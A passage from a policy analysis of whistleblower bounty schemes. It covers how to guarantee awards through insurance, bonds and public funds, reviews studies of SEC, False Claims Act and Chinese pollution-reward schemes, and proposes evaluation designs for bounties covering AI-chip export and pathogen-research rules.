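| Arrangement | Most the start-up can lose | Most the informant can receive |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | $10 million | $3 million |
| $100 million of insurance, with no penalty in the contract | The premium | $30 million |
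| $100 million bond, which the start-up must repay | $10 million | $30 million |
| Minimum assets of $50 million | $50 million, if it can raise the money to operate | $15 million |
| Public fund that pays 30% of the fine imposed | $10 million | $30 million |

Compulsory liability insurance is common for drivers, and similar rules apply to companies that transport hazardous waste. This insurance usually compensates victims, so a technology law would have to extend it to cover fines. Shavell's analysis shows that compulsory insurance is most useful where insurers can check precautions, such as locks on a laboratory or controls on who can use a computing cluster.

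A minimum-asset rule ensures that violators have something to lose, but it also excludes small companies that could operate responsibly. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected cost of about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would keep out owners willing to pay that expected cost. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) finds that banning judgment-proof people completely can be best when they control how much harm an accident does. This might justify excluding poorly funded laboratories from the most dangerous pathogen research.

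With a surety bond, the issuer promises to pay if its client does not, then demands the money back from the client. Hanson mentions bonded contractors as an existing form of vouching. The law's objection to insured fines applies less to bonds, because the offender still owes the money. The issuer can also ask the owners to pledge their own property. If the start-up's owners pledged $25 million, they and the company would together have $35 million to lose. With a 0.5 chance of having to pay, the expected penalty would be $17.5 million, more than the $15 million gain.

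Bonds could also help with chip smuggling if resellers had to post them before receiving restricted chips. For the foreign reseller with only $2 million to seize, a $50 million bond would raise the 30% bounty from $600,000 to $15.6 million. Some honest small resellers might not be able to get a bond, and smugglers who bought chips further down the supply chain could avoid the requirement.

A public fund can pay informants when violators have no money. New York and New Jersey have used similar funds to compensate people injured by drivers who can't pay. The SEC's award fund and the one in the chip bill hold money from past fines, but each award depends on what the government collects in that case. Under those rules, the start-up's informant would still get at most $3 million. A legislature could instead base the award on the fine imposed and use other violators' fines to pay the remaining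 $27 million.

That would give the start-up's owners a way to cheat. They could break the rule, have a friend report it, lose their $10 million company and share a $30 million award. Capping the award at $9 million would remove the profit, but it would pay the honest insider only half of the $18 million she needs.

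## Measuring whether bounties deter

Legislatures will want to know whether bounties reduce violations, but agencies usually publish counts of tips, fines and awards instead. In the first ten years of its scheme, the SEC received more than 52,000 tips, collected almost $5 billion in sanctions and awarded more than $1.1 billion to informants. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* points out that those totals don't prove the scheme deterred anyone.

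### Why recoveries are a poor guide

The fines a government collects in a year depend on three numbers:

fines collected = V × p × F

V is the number of violations, F is the average fine and p, as before, is the chance that a violator pays. The next table uses invented figures:

| | Violations | Share caught | Average fine | Fines collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bounty | 100 | 10% | $10 million | $100 million |
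| Violations double | 200 | 10% | $10 million | $200 million |
| Detection doubles | 100 | 20% | $10 million | $200 million |
| One huge verdict doubles the average fine | 100 | 10% | $20 million | $200 million |
| Detection rises and most companies start to obey | 10 | 50% | $10 million | $50 million |

Recoveries alone don't show whether a bounty deters violations. They double in three cases where nobody has been deterred, and halve in the one case where the bounty works. If a bounty stopped every violation, recoveries would fall to zero.

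Real totals can mislead in the same way. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) examined health-care suits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act. About 75 of these suits settled each year from 1995 onwards, but the total value of the settlements grew from $81 million in 1995 to over $4 billion in 2012. A single $1.5 billion settlement with the drug company GlaxoSmithKline accounted for much of the 2012 figure.

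The number of tips is also ambiguous, because it may fall when companies obey the rule or when employees no longer believe anyone will act. To measure deterrence, a researcher has to estimate how many violations would have happened without the bounty, usually by finding a comparison group that the bounty didn't affect.

### Medicare savings after qui tam suits

Leder-Luis estimated the savings from four groups of suits, which together accused hundreds of health-care providers and companies of cheating Medicare. For three groups, he compared spending on the disputed care with spending on other kinds of care that had grown in a similar way, sometimes in different years. For the fourth, he compared the accused hospitals with hospitals in states that had no defendants. He counted the gap that opened over the five years after the first suit as the saving.

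| Allegation | Settlements | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated their costs to get extra payments for expensive patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| Hospitals admitted patients who did not need to stay | $172 million | $1.22 billion |
| Hospitals kept back-surgery patients in unnecessarily | $214 million | $0.28 billion |
| Allergan promoted Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$0.04 billion |

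The savings total $18.9 billion, about ten times the settlements. But 92% of the savings come from the extra payments for expensive patients. The other three groups together account for about $1.5 billion in savings and about $1 billion in settlements.

The largest saving in Leder-Luis's main estimate also depends on the assumption that the extra payments would have kept climbing if nobody had sued. If spending in all four groups had instead stayed level, the total saving would be $5.56 billion, still almost three times the settlements. Medicare also changed the formula for the extra payments around the same time, which could explain part of the fall, though the suits may have helped prompt that change.

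Leder-Luis found no deterrence in the Botox case, where spending rose slightly compared with spending on similar treatments. The drug regulator approved Botox for migraines about two months after the settlement, so a use that had been improper became legitimate.

To see whether chance could explain his results, Leder-Luis repeated the calculation for the comparison groups, which had faced no such suits. None had a fall as large as the one in extra payments. But for the back operation, 4 of the 30 comparison groups had a fall at least as large, so that result is much less certain.

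These four groups were among the largest successful cases, but they account for only about 7% of the money from health-care whistleblower settlements. Smaller suits may deter less. The estimates also leave out any other kinds of fraud that the suits discouraged, so the true saving may be larger. Most importantly, Leder-Luis measures what happened after particular suits, and does not estimate how much fraud there would be if the False Claims Act offered no reward.

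### Accounting fraud after the SEC scheme began

The SEC's scheme started in 2011 for all listed American companies at once, so a comparison group has been harder to find. Researchers have also had to measure suspicious accounting instead of proven fraud, because the number of proven frauds rises when detection improves.

Wiedman and Zhu (2023) found in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program on financial reporting securities violations* that the likelihood of fraud fell significantly after the scheme began. An earlier version, which they describe in *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), covered 2006 to 2014 and looked at accruals, which are amounts a company records before cash changes hands, such as a sale the customer has not yet paid for. Unusual accruals can be a sign that managers are manipulating the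 accounts.

Abnormal accruals fell by about 11%, and measures of aggressive reporting fell more in the United States than in Canada. They did not fall significantly at American health-care companies, which already faced bounties under the False Claims Act. This is consistent with the new bounty causing the fall elsewhere, although a small group of companies can also show no significant fall by chance.

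The main weakness is the timing, because the 2008 financial crisis falls in the "before" period and the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the scheme, changed many other rules too. Wiedman and Zhu control for those changes and for economic trends, but no such adjustment is perfect. They also found that companies improved their internal reporting programmes and appointed more capable people to their audit committees, which suggests how a bounty might reduce fraud even at companies where nobody reports to the SEC.

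Berger and Lee found a comparison group within the United States. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own versions of the False Claims Act that could cover financial fraud. If a state pension fund owned shares in a company that falsified its accounts, a whistleblower could claim to have exposed a fraud against the state. Companies whose shares those funds held already faced a bounty, so the SEC's scheme changed less for them.

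Compared with the comparison companies, the newly exposed ones became 12% to 22% less likely to commit fraud, depending on the model. Berger and Lee measured this with the F-score, which uses a company's accounts to estimate the chance of manipulation. Pension funds choose which shares to buy, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The SEC's scheme also covered the comparison companies, so the estimate could miss some of the scheme's effect.

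Berger and Lee multiply the middle of their range, 17%, by a separate estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud. The result suggests that the scheme prevents fraud at about 1.9% of large companies. This estimate is rough at best, because it assumes that actual fraud falls in proportion to the F-score.

### Companies that moved their accountants

Those results are for companies based in the United States. The working paper *Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor* (Lin, Song and Wang, 2025) studies foreign companies with American operations from 2005 to 2015. It compares companies registered with the SEC, which the agency's bounty scheme covers, with unregistered ones.

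After the scheme began, the covered companies cut their US-based accountants by 7% more than companies that were not covered. Their other US staff and US sales did not change significantly. They hired fewer accountants in the United States and more abroad, but tried to keep their senior US accountants, who knew the most and might have reported it if they lost their jobs. The quality of the covered companies' financial reporting also fell.

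Companies that register with the SEC may differ from those that don't, and a company might move accounting work abroad just to save money. But saving money would not easily explain why the companies kept their senior staff. The cuts were also larger at companies more exposed to corruption and at those operating in countries that cooperate less with American regulators. A developer worried about a technology bounty could similarly move the engineers who see its training logs and leave its sales office in place.

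### Whistleblowing without a bounty

Some of the best evidence on deterrence comes from cases where something other than the potential reward changed. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* compared companies that had faced a whistleblower's allegation with similar companies that had not. Misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell at the accused companies and stayed lower for at least two years after the year of the allegation.

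POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* reports that Wilde identified 317 public companies where an employee had complained of retaliation between 2003 and 2010. The SEC's bounty scheme had not yet started, so it can't explain the decrease in misconduct. But some of the misconduct might have subsided anyway, because employees may be most likely to speak up when it is at its worst. The sample also leaves out whistleblowers who never filed a retaliation complaint.

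A leak from LGT Bank in Liechtenstein provides a different kind of evidence. In February 2008, the public learned that Heinrich Kieber had taken customer files from the bank. Shares in Swiss banks known for helping tax evaders lost 2.2% of their value in four days, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion by individuals*. The Max Planck Society's *The deterrence effect of whistleblowing* (2022) reports that deposits in tax havens fell by more than 10% compared with deposits elsewhere. Both figures come from Johannesen and Stolper's *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2021), which also found that later leaks had similar but smaller effects.

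The leak came during a financial crisis, when people had other reasons to move money. Johannesen and Stolper found that other news about tax evasion had not moved bank shares in the same way. This makes the leak a more convincing cause of the fall in share prices, but it doesn't show what happened to the deposits. Some depositors may have declared their money, while others may have hidden it better. Either way, they were reacting to the risk of exposure, and the study can't show whether a bounty would have produced more leaks.

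The strongest research design is an experiment in China. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2023), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose which polluting companies would face public appeals and which would face private ones. *Citizen Participation and Government Accountability*, a later account of the experiment, reports that public appeals to the regulator on social media cut subsequent violations by 60%, air pollution emissions by 12.4% and water pollution emissions by 3.8%.

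Private appeals led to smaller improvements than public ones. This is a drawback for a technology bounty, because reports about a pathogen or an AI model often have to stay secret. An agency that can't publish such reports could still publish how many it received and how quickly it acted.

### Whether the money makes the difference

None of the three studies of a report or leak tests the effect of payment. The SEC studies involve a bounty, but Congress introduced it together with stronger protection against retaliation, so they measure the combined effect of both.

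Berger and Lee come closest to isolating the effect of the bounty itself. They found that a company became 11.5% less likely to commit fraud once a state law let whistleblowers earn a bounty for reporting it, and that the effect was larger where whistleblowers had more to gain. Lee's earlier thesis, based on the same idea, estimated the reduction at 7%. In other comparisons between states, however, higher rewards for exposing health-care fraud did not bring in more or better qui tam suits, and the suits took longer.

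Rewards for reporting environmental violations could answer more of this question. Iwasaki's case for them rests on law and psychology, but China already offers them on a large scale. Qujing Municipal Government's *曲靖市环境违法行为有奖举报暂行办法* (2016) promised rewards for reporting offences such as hidden discharge pipes and faked monitoring data. In April 2020, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *关于实施生态环境违法行为举报奖励制度的指导意见* (2020) told local departments nationwide to set up reward schemes and encouraged company insiders to report. That August, Hebei province announced rewards of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), according to Reuters' *Smog-prone Chinese province Hebei to offer big rewards for pollution whistle-blowers* (2020). Such schemes are still in use, and Shanghai Ecology and Environment Bureau's *上海市生态环境违法行为举报奖励办法* (2026) set new rules in May 2026.

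No published study seems to isolate the effect of these payments on pollution. Wang and Dong (2026), in *公众强制监督赋能企业绿色治理了吗？*, found that reports to a national environmental hotline improved the environmental management of listed companies between 2013 and 2020, partly by prompting tougher enforcement. But they didn't test the effect of paying people to report, and people may report more in places where officials already respond well.

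Cities started paying rewards at different times, so a better study could compare pollution in cities that had begun with pollution in similar cities that had not. China automatically collects hourly emissions data from about 25,000 companies, so researchers would not have to rely on the number of tips. They would still need to separate the effect of the rewards from that of the wider campaign against pollution that China launched in 2014.

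### What bounties cost

Berger and Lee did not assess the costs of the SEC's scheme, and most other research on deterrence also concentrates on the benefits. Researchers have best measured the cost of agency time. Leder-Luis estimated that health-care suits cost the government at most $108.5 million in 2018: $99.1 million for the Justice Department, $7.1 million for the health department's lawyers and $2.3 million for the courts. He deliberately overestimated each amount. The burden on a small agency can still be much greater, as it was in New York, where idling complaints took up most of the agency's administrative staff's time.

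Estimates of defence costs are largely guesswork. Leder-Luis doubled the median cost of a malpractice suit, $122,140, and multiplied the result by the 446 health-care suits that whistleblowers filed in 2018, which gives about $109 million. If the plaintiff and defendant each spent the doubled amount, the total would be $218 million. A large drug company could easily spend far more than $244,280 defending a suit. Only 36% of the health-care suits in his data recovered any money, and the median suit lasted 2.6 years, so many defendants must have paid lawyers for years in cases that brought the government nothing.

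Nobody has a good estimate of how common wrongful penalties or fabricated reports are. A settlement doesn't show whether the company was guilty, since cautious companies sometimes settle weak cases.

Excessive caution is almost as hard to measure. In the back-surgery case, Leder-Luis checked whether moving patients to outpatient care harmed them and found no evidence that it did. That is reassuring about one operation, but he did not measure what companies spent on extra compliance. If an AI lab abandons a lawful safety project because its lawyers are nervous, there may be no record that the project was possible.

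Whistleblowers received more than $4.2 billion in awards from the health-care suits in Leder-Luis's data. Like Givati, he treats the awards as a transfer, not a loss to society. But he accepts that they would be poor value for the government if it could recover similar sums without whistleblowers, for example by using software to search its own billing records. An evaluation of a technology bounty should likewise compare it with spending the money on more inspectors.

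### An evaluation plan for a technology bounty

Evaluation is much easier if the legislature plans it before anyone can claim an award. With a bounty for breaches of chip-export rules, for example, the agency could divide exporters into two groups by lottery, then offer the bounty for violations by the first group this year and by the second group next year. If officials instead began with the riskiest exporters, violations in that group might fall even if the bounty had no effect, because they had been unusually high.

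At the end of the first year, inspectors would audit a random sample of companies from each group, whether or not anyone had reported them. If they found violations at 12% of companies in the first group and 18% in the second, the difference could easily be due to chance with only 100 audits per group. The agency would need about 550 audits per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

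An audit programme that large might be possible for companies that trade in chips, but it would be impossible for companies that train the most advanced AI models, because there are only a handful of them. For these, the agency could instead introduce bounties for different violations at different times, perhaps for unregistered computing clusters in the first year and false safety reports in the second. This would provide weaker evidence, since a single company could change the results.

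Random audits also help estimate the share of violations that informants report. If inspectors find 40 violations and informants had already reported 12 of them, the reporting rate is about 30%. But audits miss some violations, and a bounty might lead companies to hide them better, which would look like deterrence. The agency can test its inspectors by asking a few companies to plant harmless discrepancies in their records and counting how many the inspectors find. If inspectors find a smaller share each year, a fall in recorded violations is weaker evidence of deterrence.

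The agency should also keep a record of every tip it rejects, with the date, the alleged violation and the reason. If it receives 5,000 tips a year and investigates 10% of them in the first year but 5% in the second, investigations would fall from 500 to 250 even if companies behaved as before. An independent inspector who samples the rejected tips could also check old ones against violations that came to light later.

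Researchers can study such records on a large scale. For *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) obtained records of more than a million tips to the US workplace-safety regulator, including the company, place and type of violation. Tips prompt about 22% of that regulator's inspections. A technology agency could give researchers similar data but would have to remove details that might identify an informant or reveal a dangerous method.

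Researchers could test for displacement abroad by copying Lin and colleagues' comparison. They would track companies covered by the bounty and similar companies outside it, recording where each employs engineers who might witness a violation, sends its chips and builds data centres. If the covered companies move only these engineers abroad, they are probably avoiding the bounty rather than obeying the rule.

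Companies can also switch to a different kind of harm within the same country. In Leder-Luis's back-surgery case, increased spending on outpatient operations offset nearly half of the fall in spending on hospital stays. Anyone evaluating a compute limit should therefore look for training runs that end just below it.

None of these steps separates the effect of the money from that of the protection. To do that, the agency could give every informant the same protection and reporting channel but set the minimum award at 10% of the fine in some regions and 20% in others, chosen by lottery. Some informants would receive less than others who took the same risk, which is hard to defend for long. A legislature might accept this for two or three years if everyone would then get the higher rate, provided it proved more effective.

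### Violations too rare to count

This plan would not work for violations that almost never happen. Suppose that, without a bounty, someone would run an illegal and extremely dangerous pathogen experiment once every 20 years on average, and that a bounty halves the rate. The chance of a decade with no such experiment would rise from 61% to 78%, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence that the bounty worked. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 20 years, officials would have to go about 60 years without a case and be sure that they had not missed one. A single experiment during that time could cause a catastrophe.

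Evaluators need to measure something more common instead. For pathogen research, they could count unlicensed purchases of restricted materials, gaps in laboratory logs and accidents that nearly released something dangerous. For AI, they could count unregistered clusters and mismatches between the computing a developer reports and the electricity it uses. Random audits could track all of these from year to year.

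The agency could also have investigators pose as customers, ask chip sellers to ship to a forbidden destination, and record how many agree. It could confidentially survey engineers on whether they know how to report a violation and whether they think anyone would act on a report, although their answers may not match what they would do.

Prices are another possible measure, since smugglers should charge more if a bounty makes smuggling more dangerous. Johannesen and Stolper similarly used bank share prices to judge how seriously investors took the risk of exposure. Suppose the premium for smuggled chips over legal ones rises from 20% to 60%. That could mean the bounty is working, but a chip shortage or a surge in demand could also raise the premium, so researchers would need to compare prices with those of other smuggled goods that the bounty does not cover.

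All of these measures rest on the assumption that whatever reduces common breaches also reduces catastrophic ones. This could be wrong, since a reckless company might file every form on time while hiding a dangerous experiment. Researchers can partly check the assumption by testing whether the companies responsible for known serious violations had previously committed more minor breaches than similar companies. If they had not, a fall in minor breaches would be little evidence that the catastrophic risk had fallen.
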